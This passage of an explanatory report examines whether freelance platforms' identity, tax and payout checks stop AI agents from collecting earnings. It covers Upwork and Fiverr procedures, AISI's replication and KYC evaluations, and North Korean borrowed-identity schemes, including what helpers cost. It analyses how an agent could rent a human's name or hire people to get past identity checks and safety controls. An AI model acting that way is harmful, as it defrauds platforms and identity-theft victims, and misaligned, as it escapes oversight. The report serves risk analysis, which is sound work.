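# Identity, tax and payout requirements on freelance platforms, and whether they stop AI sellers

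## How freelance platforms work and what it takes to be paid

A freelance platform is a website where people and firms sell work by the job, mostly to clients they have never met. The work may be a logo, a repaired computer program or a thousand labelled photographs. The company that runs the site shows the offers, carries the messages, collects the client's money, keeps a share and passes the rest to the seller. (Upwork and Fiverr, two of the largest such companies, call the seller a freelancer.)

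A freelance platform usually checks a seller's identity before paying them. It may ask for a passport, a selfie, a tax number and a bank account in the same name. People and registered firms can supply these or their equivalents. An AI agent, a program built on an AI model that takes many steps online toward a goal, has none of them, though it may well be able to do the work. How far these requirements would stop an agent from collecting money depends a good deal on when in a job they apply.

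### Three kinds of platform

Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com are open marketplaces where anyone can make an account and start looking for clients. According to the personal-finance site NerdWallet, clients on Fiverr search the site and approach sellers, while sellers on Upwork bid for work by sending proposals. Each proposal uses some "Connects", and basic members get ten of these tokens free each month.

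Toptal is a screened network that selects sellers before clients see them and matches them with jobs itself, so sellers don't bid for them. According to Toptal's *Talent Frequently Asked Questions*, the seller's main contract is with Toptal, not the client.

Microtask sites divide work into pieces that take seconds or minutes, such as tagging one image, and pay by the piece. Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon closed in 2026, was the best known, and Clickworker works similarly. Workers on Mechanical Turk didn't have to write a proposal or pass an interview. But under its *Participation Agreement*, everyone who used the site declared that they were at least 18 and had authority to bind themselves or their company. They also had to give accurate information, including anything else Amazon might want to verify their identity. The declaration also covered access "by automated means", so a person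 who used the site through a program was still making it.

### A $500 job on Upwork

Suppose a client on Upwork offers a fixed price of $500 for a small website, and a new seller wants the job.

The seller starts by creating a profile that describes a person. When Upwork checks identity, the profile photo has to show the seller clearly, as they look now, and the country on the profile has to match the one on their identity document. Upwork may check when the seller is new, when they apply for a job open only to people in the United States, when it notices a mismatch, or when some time has passed since the last check. The seller then has seven days to produce a government document with a photo, signature, name, date of birth and address (a passport can lack the address). Upwork may also ask for a phone photo or a short video call to check whether the document and the profile show the same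 person.

Upwork says a seller "might" have to verify their identity, so some sellers presumably win work before anyone looks at a document. Once Upwork has asked, a seller who doesn't comply can't send proposals, accept direct offers or withdraw earnings, and in serious cases Upwork may return the money to clients. Sellers can also pay 35 Connects to go through the check early and get a badge.

The seller then submits a proposal with a price. At this point Upwork shows its fee, which ranges from 0% to 15% depending on the contract and stays fixed from then on. At 10%, the seller would keep $450 of the $500. The client picks the seller, and the two have a contract.

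The client now has to put the $500 into escrow before the seller starts work. In escrow, a third party keeps the payment in a secure account until both sides have met the terms of their agreement, according to Freelancer.com's *Californian Milestone Payment Regulation*. California requires an independent, licensed escrow service for its residents, so Freelancer.com uses Escrow.com, a sister business, for them. Upwork uses Payment Escrow Inc., which was called Upwork Escrow Inc. until recently. Only the name changed, according to Upwork's *What to know about the Payment Escrow Inc. name change*. A client can fund a larger job one stage, or "milestone", at a time, with a minimum of $5, according to Upwork's *What happens to the money I deposit for future milestone payments?*. Upwork advises sellers to look for the label "Funded" before they begin.

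The seller builds the website and presses a button to submit it. Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work* sets out what can happen next:

- The client approves, and the money moves on.
- The client asks for changes, and the review period starts again when the seller resubmits.
- The client does nothing for 14 days, and Upwork releases the money automatically.
- The client asks for a refund, and the seller has seven days to agree or dispute it.

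On release, the escrow company credits the seller with the full $500 and then subtracts Upwork's fee, under a clause of Upwork's terms that ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, reproduces. The remainder stays out of reach for another five days. Upwork holds it because of fraud and chargebacks, where a client's bank reverses a card payment after the fact. (Hourly contracts run on a different clock: Upwork bills each week from Monday to Sunday, and the earnings come free ten days later.)

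The steps from the deposit to the end of the hold don't normally require new personal information about the seller. Upwork could order another identity check at any time, but the escrow process depends on whether the client has paid and the seller has delivered.

That changes when the seller wants to withdraw money. *How to get paid on Upwork* (2013, revised in August 2026) lists the tax form first and the withdrawal method second. Upwork requires a form from every seller, wherever they live, because it is an American company. A seller in the United States fills in Form W-9 with a legal name and a taxpayer identification number (TIN), which identifies a person or firm to a tax authority. The TIN is a Social Security number for most individuals and an employer number for a company. Sellers elsewhere use Form W-8BEN, or W-8BEN-E if the seller is a company. An American seller who leaves out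 the number or gives an invalid one can't withdraw, and Upwork has to withhold federal income tax from their earnings. If the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) finds an error in the number, the seller has 15 days to correct it and avoid that withholding.

Last, the seller chooses a payout method: a bank account, PayPal, Payoneer outside the United States, or M-Pesa in Kenya. The name on that account has to match the name on the identity document, down to middle names and special characters. Upwork allows some exceptions for common variants, such as Bob for Robert, and for transgender users. A seller whose account it flags can also try to show that they are an authorised user. A new method takes three days to become active. Upwork says a transfer to a US bank then takes two to five business days. The seller might therefore have the money one to two weeks after delivery if the client approves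 at once, or three to four weeks after delivery if the client never answers.

The matching names seem to me the part that matters most here. (A wrong digit or a blurred photo is only a nuisance.)

A government issues the identity document, a tax authority issues the tax number, and a bank or payment company provides the account. All three have to be in the same name, so anyone inventing a seller would have to get the same false identity past several institutions. A real person who lends their name can supply all three.

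### The same job on Fiverr

Fiverr checks identity earlier in the process. Publishing a first offer, called a Gig, unlocks the verification task. Where Fiverr requires verification, the Gig stays out of the public catalogue until the seller has finished it. Fiverr's *Verifying your identity as a new freelancer* lists a phone number (internet numbers such as Google Voice don't work), details of the seller's professional status, a physical identity document and a selfie. Individuals typically get five attempts at the document check. A registered business gives its registration number and proof of its address instead.

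Every seller also has to declare whether they are a "U.S. person" for tax purposes. According to Fiverr's *W-9 collection*, those who say yes have 30 days to complete a W-9 before Fiverr pauses their Gigs. This penalty limits the seller's ability to find work, whereas Upwork's affects withdrawals.

After the client completes the order, Fiverr holds the revenue for 14 days, or seven for some established sellers. Fiverr's *Your earnings page* also describes a 1% fee that lets eligible sellers skip the wait. According to Fiverr's *Withdrawing your earnings & managing payout methods*, sellers must enter a code sent to their registered phone to withdraw money, and can link each payout method to only one Fiverr account. A seller who chooses Payoneer must also register with that company, and Fiverr's *Setting up Payoneer as a payout method* tells sellers to use only an account in their own name.

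NerdWallet puts Fiverr's share at 20%. On that figure, and leaving aside taxes and currency conversion, the $500 comes out roughly like this:

| Route | Platform's share | Payout fee | Seller receives | Wait after the client approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork at 0%, US bank, US tax address | $0 | $0 | $500 | 5 days, then 2–5 business days |
| Upwork at 15%, US bank, foreign tax address | $75 | $2.99 | $422.01 | 5 days, then 2–5 business days |
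| Fiverr, PayPal | $100 | $0 | $400 | 14 days, then 24 hours |
| Fiverr, Payoneer balance | $100 | $3 | $397 | 14 days, then up to 2 business days |

### Toptal's screening

Toptal requires much more before a seller can earn anything, mostly proof of ability. Toptal's *Why 3%?* describes an interview in English that also assesses personality, followed by tests of technical knowledge, a live session of exercises set by specialists in the applicant's field, and a test project lasting one to three weeks. The whole process takes two to five weeks.

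Toptal's *Hire the Top 3% of Freelance Talent* gives pass rates of 24.4% for communication, 7.4% for core skills, 3.6% for the live problem-solving stage and 3.2% for the test project, with 3% left after continued review. These figures only make sense as shares of all applicants, which means that about three in four applicants fail the communication stage, about half of those who reach the live session fail it, and only about one in nine of those who reach the test project fail it. The figures are advertising and deserve some caution, but they suggest that Toptal rejects most applicants before the test project, which is the stage most like ordinary paid work. An AI agent that could build the test project would first have to get through live conversations with people.

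However, an interview does not establish a person's legal name. Toptal's public descriptions of its screening don't mention an identity document, though it may still ask for one. Turing, another company that places remote workers, says in *Project Onboarding* that it asks for a passport or driver's licence, tax forms, payment details and a signed agreement. Toptal normally pays accepted sellers every two weeks, at the full rate they set, and lets them bill through their own company.

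### Legal persons, KYC and three kinds of AI seller

Financial firms call this kind of identity check "know your customer", or KYC. The customer gives details such as a name, date of birth and address, and the firm or platform compares them with evidence from other sources, such as a government document or a company register. It then ties the account to that customer and may repeat the check later. Upwork cites a US government KYC programme as one reason for its own checks. KYC establishes who holds the account, so a seller can pass it without showing who, or what, will do the work.

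The customer at the end of this procedure must be a legal person, meaning a human being or organisation that can legally own property, make contracts and be sued. The law gives this status to human beings at birth and to organisations when they form under its rules, but no major legal system has given it to software. The law therefore treats an AI system more like a tool, and the rights and debts that arise from its work fall to the people or companies behind it.

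So a great deal depends on who is behind the agent, and there are three cases to keep apart.

A supervised agent works through the account of a person who has verified their own identity and knows what the agent does. That person provides the face for identity checks, the tax number and the bank account. ConductAtlas reports that Upwork's July 2026 terms let invited users connect outside AI agents to their accounts in a trial. The agents can read information and draft proposals and messages without confirmation each time, but they can't move money or finalise a contract on their own.

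An agent on a borrowed identity uses an account or documents that belong to someone else, whether lent, rented, bought or stolen. The documents may be genuine and every name may match, but the named person is not running the account. The tax form and payout details do little to reveal this.

An unaided agent has no person, company or borrowed identity behind it. It might be able to write the proposal and build the website if Upwork had not yet asked for an identity document. But it could not withdraw the $450, because it has no legal name or tax number to put on the required form and no bank account of its own.

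## The view that an agent on its own cannot get paid

On this view, an unaided agent could not collect the money for any freelance work it did, because platforms like Upwork pay into accounts that institutions open in the name of a legal person, and an agent is not a legal person.

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that AI agents "can’t open a bank account", in a post that PYMNTS's *Coinbase CEO Criticizes Crypto Firms’ AI Pivots* reproduces. In March he said this was because agents can't meet KYC requirements (FinTech Weekly, 2026). Armstrong has an interest in saying so, because he proposes that agents use crypto wallets, which can be created without an identity check, and Coinbase had built the infrastructure for this a month before his March comments.

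Superteam offers more persuasive evidence, because it wants agents as sellers. It runs a site where AI agents compete for bounties paid in cryptocurrency, and it tells them in its instructions that they don't complete KYC and that "A human must claim the agent for payouts." An agent that wins passes a code to a person, who signs in, completes a profile and takes over the winning submission.

The big freelance platforms are less explicit. Upwork says it checks identity because "Knowing people are who they say they are is important for everyone's security", which assumes that the seller is a person. Among risk analysts, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, comes closest to the view. It has tested whether AI models could copy themselves across the internet, which would involve getting money and passing KYC checks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the models are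 "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions".

Armstrong's point about wallets narrows the claim, since an agent may well be able to receive cryptocurrency from someone willing to send it. But Upwork doesn't offer payouts to crypto wallets, so the view applies to platforms that pay into named accounts, which covers most ordinary freelance work.

### One name in three places

The case for this view starts with Upwork's rule that a seller's identity document, withdrawal method and tax information must all carry the same name. If Upwork hasn't yet asked a seller for an identity document, it compares the name on their bank account with the name they gave for tax. For wire transfers, it also sends the tax name with the payment, and it warns that the receiving bank may delay or reject the payment if the account is in another name.

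Suppose an unaided agent invents a seller called Maria Lindt and submits a forged identity card, which the platform accepts. The agent now needs a bank account in that name, and banks do their own KYC. If Lindt is supposed to be American, the agent also needs a taxpayer number that the IRS has on file for that name. The forgery makes these steps harder because it ties the agent to a name that no bank or tax office has on record. When Upwork verifies a seller's location as well as their identity, the address must also match across the Upwork profile, the identity document and a statement.

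The exceptions to the name rule still involve a named person. A seller who uses a joint account may have to show a bank statement with both holders' names. One who uses a company's account may need a statement, business licence or founding document that names both the seller and the company. Whether a company could replace the person altogether is a separate question. Payment firms have similar rules for businesses. For example, Stripe's *Acceptable verification documents by country* requires the name on an American company's document to match exactly the name registered with the IRS.

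A seller who passes once may have to pass again. Upwork warns of "frequent identity verifications" as a matter of routine, and it may also check a seller who returns after a suspension. *Freelancer Identity Verification*, a guide from the money-transfer company Remitly, lists several points when a freelancer may face a check, including at registration, before the first withdrawal, after a certain volume of transactions, when account details change, and when something looks unusual. Upwork's outside verification provider keeps selfies for up to three years, which would allow it to compare a seller's face with an earlier picture, though Upwork's help page doesn't mention this.

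The order of events also favours the platform, because the seller delivers the work before withdrawing the earnings. Upwork can demand a document in between, while it can still withhold the money, and a seller who can't produce one doesn't get paid. Upwork also warns that deliberately uploading a false document is a crime and that it may report attempts. The threat presumably has little effect on a program with nobody behind it, but losing the earnings would still defeat the purpose of selling.

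### How far the checks multiply

Take three checks, and suppose that a false seller gets past each of them 30% of the time. (The number is made up for the example.) If the checks are independent, the chance of passing all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027,

or 2.7%. Out of 1,000 false sellers, 27 get paid. Repetition has the same effect even when each check is weak. A seller with a 90% chance of surviving any one check has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten of them.

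The intuition behind the chain depends heavily on the three checks being independent. The chance of passing all three is the chance of passing the first, times the chance of passing the second *for those who passed the first*, times the chance of passing the third for those who passed both. These later chances can be much higher than 30%.

If 300 of the 1,000 false sellers hold a complete set of some real person's documents and the other 700 have nothing usable, each check still passes 300 sellers. But the same 300 pass every time, so 30% of the false sellers get paid, about eleven times the figure obtained by multiplying the pass rates. Three pass rates of 30% are compatible with any overall pass rate from zero to 30%. A platform that knows only how often each check fails can't tell where in that range its overall rate falls.

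Real checks look more like the second case. The name-matching rule is there to make sure that all the documents belong to one person, and somebody who has borrowed a whole identity meets that condition without effort. Repeated checks may be the least independent of all, since a person who lends their face in March can often lend it again in June. (North Korean IT workers, who have taken remote jobs under other people's names, are the best-known example.)

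None of this helps an unaided agent, though, because by definition it has no real person's documents. If one of the checks compares the seller with a record that the agent can't be in, such as a bank's list of verified customers, the agent has almost no chance of passing that check, and so almost no chance of passing them all, whether or not the checks are independent. The strongest version of the view therefore depends on there being one working check of this kind that the seller must pass to get paid, not on multiplying a series of 30% chances.

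### Tests of AI models on money and identity tasks

AISI built a benchmark called RepliBench (2025) to measure the skills a model would need to replicate itself without help. Its 20 evaluations include tasks that would also matter to an AI seller, such as passing KYC checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI has tracked 11 of the 20 over time. These cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and computers to run it on, copying the model onto them and keeping it there. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model.

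The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these 11 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The results by stage count against the view that money is the main obstacle. The five strongest models of the third quarter of 2025 did best at the early stages, which AISI describes as obtaining compute and money, and struggled with the later ones.

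The 60% figure covers all 11 evaluations together, so it isn't the rate at which AI passes KYC checks. The tasks are also simplified, and AISI notes that a real attempt would have to complete several of them in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to unprompted. A mock identity check with no bank behind it may test whether a model can work out what to submit, but not whether a bank would find the customer in any outside record, which is the main obstacle here.

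*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded the quality of 19 studies of worrying AI behaviour. It rated the evidence on autonomous replication "Speculative" because the only two studies it assessed on the subject disagree. It counts the original RepliBench paper as weak evidence against the ability and a study by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence for it. Neither study showed a model getting through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources and evading detection, without human help. The rating is somewhat dated, because the search for studies ended in August 2025 and AISI's report with the 60% figure came out that December, according to the British government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

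Uuk and colleagues also argue that responsible researchers may never be able to run fully realistic experiments on the most dangerous abilities. The decisive test of the view that an agent cannot get paid on its own would be to let one try to deceive a real bank, which a careful laboratory won't do. The lack of documented successes is therefore weaker evidence for this view than it seems.

Published RepliBench scores seem to stop in 2025. Benchmarks that include 2026 models measure a slightly different ability, running a business. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) gave each model five attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with average assets of ¥1.43 million and Anthropic's Fable 5 with ¥805,000, and neither went bankrupt. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged ¥258,000 and went bankrupt twice, while the newer Opus 4.8 averaged ¥498,000 and never did. Models are clearly getting better at making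 money once they are in business, but these scores are weak evidence of whether anyone would open an account for them.

*Business Arena* (2026) comes closer to the question because its simulated marketplace fines agents that trade without the required approvals. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no penalised violations. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 and $39,650, or roughly $2,280 per violation for both. So some strong models respect a permission rule when breaking it costs them money. However, this result concerns how agents behave, and the view that an agent on its own cannot get paid is supposed to hold even for agents that misbehave.

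### Agents that went looking for paid work

The few reports from outside the laboratory are weak evidence. In September 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier published an email purportedly written by an AI agent in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. According to the email, the agent had 24 hours to turn $4.75 in a crypto wallet into $10, and its operator had told it not to borrow an identity, forge documents or defeat identity verification.

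The email reports that identity checks blocked the agent "zero times" in twenty hours, because something else always stopped it first. Some sites had captchas, puzzles meant to tell people from programs. Others penalised new accounts. Upwork and Fiverr were no use because their payments take too long to settle. A marketplace for agents accepted it without KYC, but the only task there that would have paid in time required a stake of $13.27 for a prize of $10.50.

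A person may have written this account. When a commenter suggested this, Schneier answered "Possibly" and said that both emails he had published read like AI. If the account is true, it supports the view's conclusion more than its reasoning, because a one-day deadline kept the agent from getting paid by a freelance platform. An agent with two months could wait for a payment to settle, but would then face the identity check.

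Trends.vc's *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced* describes an operator, Andy, who signed his agent up to seven job boards for AI agents in one night. The agent won 192 tasks on one board, but by morning Andy had no money he could spend. The problem was partly technical, because one board paid only into a type of crypto wallet he didn't have. Another agent, on a board that pays through Stripe, earned $14.99 and then lost $12.60 of it to disputes. Both agents had a human owner, and the $14.99 went to the owner's account. These are second-hand anecdotes about tiny sums, but they fit Superteam's rule: even on sites built for agents, a named person often has to collect the money.

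### Whether better models change the answer

AISI's report covers only models released by October 2025. The success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in about two and a half years and has probably kept rising since, so the failures of 2025 models are weak evidence for this view.

Defenders of this view can reply that more skill would not help, because a model that builds the client's website in a minute instead of an hour still has no legal name to put on the tax form. For the agent to have one, the law would have to change or somebody would have to lend it a name. This seems right for honest applications.

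The view is less convincing about dishonest agents. A stronger model can presumably produce a more plausible document or hold a more natural conversation, so checks that rely on appearance, such as a platform only looking at an uploaded picture, should get weaker with each generation of models. Checks against the issuer's records should hold up much better, so the view is strongest where a bank or tax authority consults its own records.

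Agents are handling more money. AISI classified over 1,000 publicly listed finance tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI tools to outside services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let a model carry out transactions rather than just read data. AISI didn't check whether the tools did what their publishers claimed. But an agent that can move money through an account can't necessarily open one, and presumably a person or company has usually opened it.

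Better models could make identity checks matter more. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as machines make work cheap, the scarce things will be the human capacity to verify it and the willingness to take responsibility for it. Platforms would then have more reason to insist on a verified person. But Catalini and colleagues also expect competition to push firms into deploying agents that nobody has verified, and a platform that depends on commission could face the same pressure.

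If verified names become scarcer relative to the work that agents can do, they also become more valuable to rent. An agent that can earn $450 on Upwork could share that money with someone who takes the payout in their own name. The names the platform checks would then all match, but the agent would need that person's help to get paid.

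## The view that borrowed identities defeat the checks, tested on North Korean IT workers

An identity check can establish who holds a freelance account, but not who builds the website afterwards. On this view, that makes the checks weak against an AI agent, which needs only one person, whether willing, paid or deceived, to pass them on its behalf.

People who hold the view can accept that an agent without human help would never withdraw the $450 from Upwork, but they think an agent can easily get that help. Whether they are right depends mostly on how many people would lend their names, at what price, and for how long before someone noticed. The best evidence therefore comes from sellers who have already worked this way. Sanctions bar North Korean IT workers from jobs with American companies, yet for years they collected pay from such companies under other people's names.

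### Borrowed identities in writing about AI risk

In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote about "rogue replication", in which models copy and fund themselves outside anyone's control. AISI's RepliBench benchmark includes passing an identity check as one step on that path. In one task, a model has to produce a selfie and a matching picture of an invented ID for a simple know-your-customer (KYC) system. AISI calls this ability crucial for a rogue agent's access to ordinary finance. The task assumes that the agent works alone. If the borrowed-identity view is right, the task tests the wrong skill, because an agent that can persuade a person to take the selfie doesn't need to generate one.

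*The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a blockchain-based economy for AI agents, warns that an agent with money could hire people to do things its own safety filters prevent it from doing, or bribe them to get past security controls. One remedy it suggests is a spending rule that lets agents buy computing power but not human labour. Such a rule would presumably bind only the agents whose owners accept it. An agent may also not need money to start with, because a helper who receives the payout in their own account can keep a share.

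Other writers trust the checks more. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that user accounts and authenticated payments tie even a malicious user to an identity, and that service providers may add more such requirements as agents spread. It allows an exception for users who first set up accounts that disguise who they are. The dispute is largely about how many users fall under that exception. Catalini and colleagues expect platforms to move towards checks that a human being is present, which they say agents cannot pass, but a person hired to take the check on an agent's behalf could.

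The nearest thing to evidence about agents themselves comes from RentAHuman.ai, a site launched in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 job offers visible there on 20 February. They classed four as "identity proxy" jobs, in which someone stands in for another person, with median pay of $60 an hour. Another eight involved credential or account fraud, with median pay of $13 per worker.

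Those prices are low next to a $450 payout, but the study doesn't show an agent renting a name. Ninety-nine of the offers came through channels built for programs, which a person can also use. The identity-proxy offers came through the ordinary web page, so a person probably posted them. It is also unclear how much anyone bought. The site marked 37 offers as completed, but 35 of those showed no place filled. One of the researchers did a small task to see how the site worked and was never paid.

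The study is more informative about deception. In the site's own data, 300 of the 303 posters were labelled "human", including all those that had posted through a program. Workers had no reliable way to tell who or what was hiring them, so a person could help an agent there without knowing it.

### The North Korean workers and the official warnings

North Korea sends skilled programmers abroad, mostly to China and Russia, to earn foreign currency for the state. A panel of experts that advises the United Nations on sanctions first reported on them in 2019. By 2020 it had found hundreds of them in China using freelance accounts in the names of people from other countries.

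The US State Department, Treasury Department and FBI's *Guidance on the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022) describes how the workers used other people's accounts to "bid on, win, work on, and get paid for projects". Some identities were stolen. Other people sold their details, rented out an existing account, or opened a new one in their own name and handed it over. A profile might show the real work history of the person who had lent it. The workers preferred text chat to video calls and often left contact with clients to intermediaries.

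According to the guidance, some workers could each earn more than $300,000 a year. The state keeps up to 90% of overseas workers' wages, and some of the workers are probably victims of forced labour.

The three agencies advised freelance platforms to identify sellers by video and to block all activity on a new account until verification is complete. The second recommendation is stricter than Upwork's current practice.

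The United States and South Korea followed with joint guidance in October 2023, and the FBI published notices in May 2024, January 2025 and July 2025. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (October 2026) reported that the workers were relying more on paid American helpers, partly because companies had become better at detecting them. The helpers, only some of whom know what they are part of, now appear on camera, sit through interviews, vouch for false identities, give fingerprints and take urine tests.

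The FBI's account partly supports both sides. Better checks evidently made it harder for the workers to operate, or they wouldn't have needed more help. But they responded by paying for more human help, as the borrowed-identity view predicts.

### The Didenko case

Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian from Kyiv, ran a website called Upworksell.com. It offered to create, sell or rent out accounts at American websites under false identities, according to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue* (2024). It also advertised credit cards and SIM cards for rent. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian Pleads Guilty in DC in Laptop Farm Scheme* says the site worked with "stolen or borrowed identities".

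From 2021, Didenko's customers used these identities to find work on freelance platforms based in California and Pennsylvania. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* doesn't name the platforms, but describes sites where people open free accounts, advertise their skills and bid on contracts. These are open marketplaces, which don't screen freelancers the way Toptal does.

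Didenko also supplied payout accounts at money transmitters, firms that move money without being banks, so his customers didn't have to open an American bank account in person. They could send their earnings from these accounts to banks abroad. The criminal complaint described proxy accounts on three freelance platforms and at three money transmitters. Because the same supplier could get a customer past both sets of checks, multiplying their failure rates gives the wrong answer.

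Some of Didenko's customers had jobs for which the employer sent a computer. He paid Americans to keep these computers running in their homes, so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. Investigators call such a home a laptop farm. Didenko had at least three, which at one point held about 79 computers. The hosts received $100 a month per laptop, according to The Record's *Ukrainian national gets 5-year sentence*. Prosecutors said he also arranged fake passports and hired people to pose as the workers in front of employers.

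Polish police arrested Didenko in May 2024, and the Justice Department seized his website that month. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy and aggravated identity theft in November 2025. In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 60 months in prison and ordered him to pay about $46,500 in restitution. He also agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million.

His customers got work at 40 American companies, which paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars. He agreed to forfeit more than prosecutors say these customers earned, so he may have had a good deal of business beyond the 40 companies.

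Two other figures often quoted about the case need care. The Justice Department confirms that Didenko managed "as many as 871 proxy identities", which is a maximum, and the complaint says only that his false identities included those of real Americans. The Record changes this to at least 871 Americans, but also reports that at least 18 people had their identities stolen. CyberScoop's *Ukrainian sentenced to 5 years in prison* gives the second figure, more than 2,500 fraudulent accounts, which does not appear in the Justice Department's announcements of the charges, the plea or the sentence. That total also includes email and social media accounts, so the number of freelance accounts must have been smaller.

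Much of the customers' income was reported to the tax authorities under the names of real people who hadn't earned it. Thirteen of the 18 known victims ended up with false tax liabilities, and one disabled woman said the theft had affected her Social Security and food benefits. A platform that checked such a seller's name against the taxpayer number would presumably have found a match, and the error would have surfaced later, when the victim got a tax bill.

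### Other prosecutions up to October 2026

In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. That November it announced five guilty pleas, including Didenko's, in schemes that had affected more than 136 companies. American courts sentenced eight laptop hosts in the five months to May 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

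The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* says two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans in their operation. Kejia Wang received 108 months, the longest sentence among the cases in the table below, and Zhenxing Wang received 92 months (The Washington Times, 2026).

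In September 2026, FBI agents searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and other devices, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026). Prosecutors in Ohio separately charged two Americans over a scheme that had reached more than 70 companies, The Korea Times' *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026) reports. No court has tested those charges yet.

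| Helpers | Companies | Workers' earnings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman, Arizona | More than 300 | At least $6.8 million | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, New Jersey | More than 100 | More than $5 million | 108 and 92 months |
| Michael Bostelle, Pennsylvania, and Juan Pena Carrillo, Texas | More than 70 | About $3 million | Charged, October 2026 |
| Erick Prince, New York | More than 64 | More than $943,000 | 18 months |
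| Oleksandr Didenko, Kyiv | 40 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | 60 months |
| Matthew Knoot, Tennessee | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | 18 months |
| Audricus Phagnasay, Jason Salazar and Alexander Travis, Georgia case | Not given | About $1.28 million | Guilty pleas, November 2025 |

Some of these cases show roughly what a helper costs. The two Wangs and four other Americans received at least $696,000, or about 14% of the $5 million. Prince received $89,000, about 9% of what the workers in his case earned, and Knoot received $15,100, about 6%. The three men in the Georgia case lent their own identities, and Travis and Salazar also took drug tests on the workers' behalf. Between them they got at least $59,347, or about 5%. (Travis, a serving soldier, received most of it.)

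At those rates, help with a $450 withdrawal would cost between $21 and $63, comparable to Upwork's own fee. The comparison is rough because the payments also covered laptop hosting and other services a freelance seller may not need, and because some helpers probably received money that investigators never traced. But the price doesn't look like much of an obstacle.

### Freelance contracts and salaried jobs

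Most of the money in the table seems to have come from ordinary remote jobs, where the company treated the worker as staff. Chapman received and forged payroll cheques, and her scheme involved sending false information to the Department of Homeland Security more than 100 times. Her house was full of laptops that employers had posted there. A client who pays $500 for a website on Upwork normally doesn't send the freelancer a laptop or ask for a drug test.

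A salaried job usually involves more contact with the employer than freelance work does, including interviews, meetings and a manager who expects to see the worker. If someone can keep up a borrowed identity through months of that, they can presumably do so for one small contract conducted by text.

Employers don't necessarily run the same checks as platforms, and nothing in the prosecutors' accounts suggests that the 300 companies in the Chapman case ran anything like Upwork's full set. Their failure to detect the workers is therefore weak evidence about how often Upwork's checks fail.

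Didenko's case is better evidence, because his customers used freelance platforms and money transmitters. But the relevant checks took place between 2021 and 2024, and the announcements don't describe them. The case shows that borrowed identities could get sellers onto freelance platforms and that his customers collected pay, but not that the same identities would pass a repeated selfie check in 2026.

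*Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports from an FBI notice that North Korean IT workers who land a salaried job increasingly hand the assignments to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria, for a fraction of the salary. They also pay freelancers to send out applications and attend interviews. So one person may be named on the contract, another may attend the interview and a third may do the work. An employer that doesn't notice when the work moves from a programmer in China to one in Nigeria may well not notice when it moves to an AI agent.

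### What an AI agent has and what it lacks

An agent already has the skills for much of the work and can message clients at any hour. The North Korean workers preferred text to video, which would also suit an agent. But it lacks several other things the workers had.

The first is the backing of a state. North Korea trains its programmers, sends them abroad and places them under managers. Kejia Wang travelled to China in 2023 to meet people involved in his scheme. An AI agent selling logos has no government behind it. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Didenko ran a business supplying identities. The complaint says he believed that *some* of his customers were North Korean, which suggests that others were not. A buyer could apparently get an identity from him without any state's help.

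The workers could also appear on a call themselves, though this was of limited use when their faces didn't match the borrowed document, which is one reason they paid other people to appear. An AI agent would need a human helper for every live check, unless artificial video could fool the check. How well platforms detect such video is a separate question.

Repeated checks increase this need, because a stolen identity includes a name and a number but not the owner's face. An agent therefore needs its "one willing human" to stay available. Help Net Security reports that, according to CrowdStrike, a security company that worked with the FBI on the Texas raids, North Korean operatives without a presence in the United States couldn't pass the identity checks for legitimate jobs. If so, they needed the helpers to get paid.

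However, one helper can cover many companies. The Wang case involved at least six American helpers and more than 100 companies, or about one helper for every 17 companies. The scheme also used at least 80 stolen identities. A freelance platform might require fewer names for the same amount of work, since one verified seller can serve many clients.

There is also the question of what stops a helper from keeping all the money. An agent can't sue, and neither, in practice, could a sanctioned worker. The FBI reports that North Korean workers have used threats of violence to demand payment. An honest commercial incentive can do some of the same job. Suppose every job pays the same amount and the helper keeps a share *s* of it. After each job there is a chance *p* that another will follow. A helper who cooperates can expect to earn *s* / (1 − *p*) jobs' worth of pay in total, while one who steals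 the first payout gets one job's worth and nothing more. Cooperation pays if

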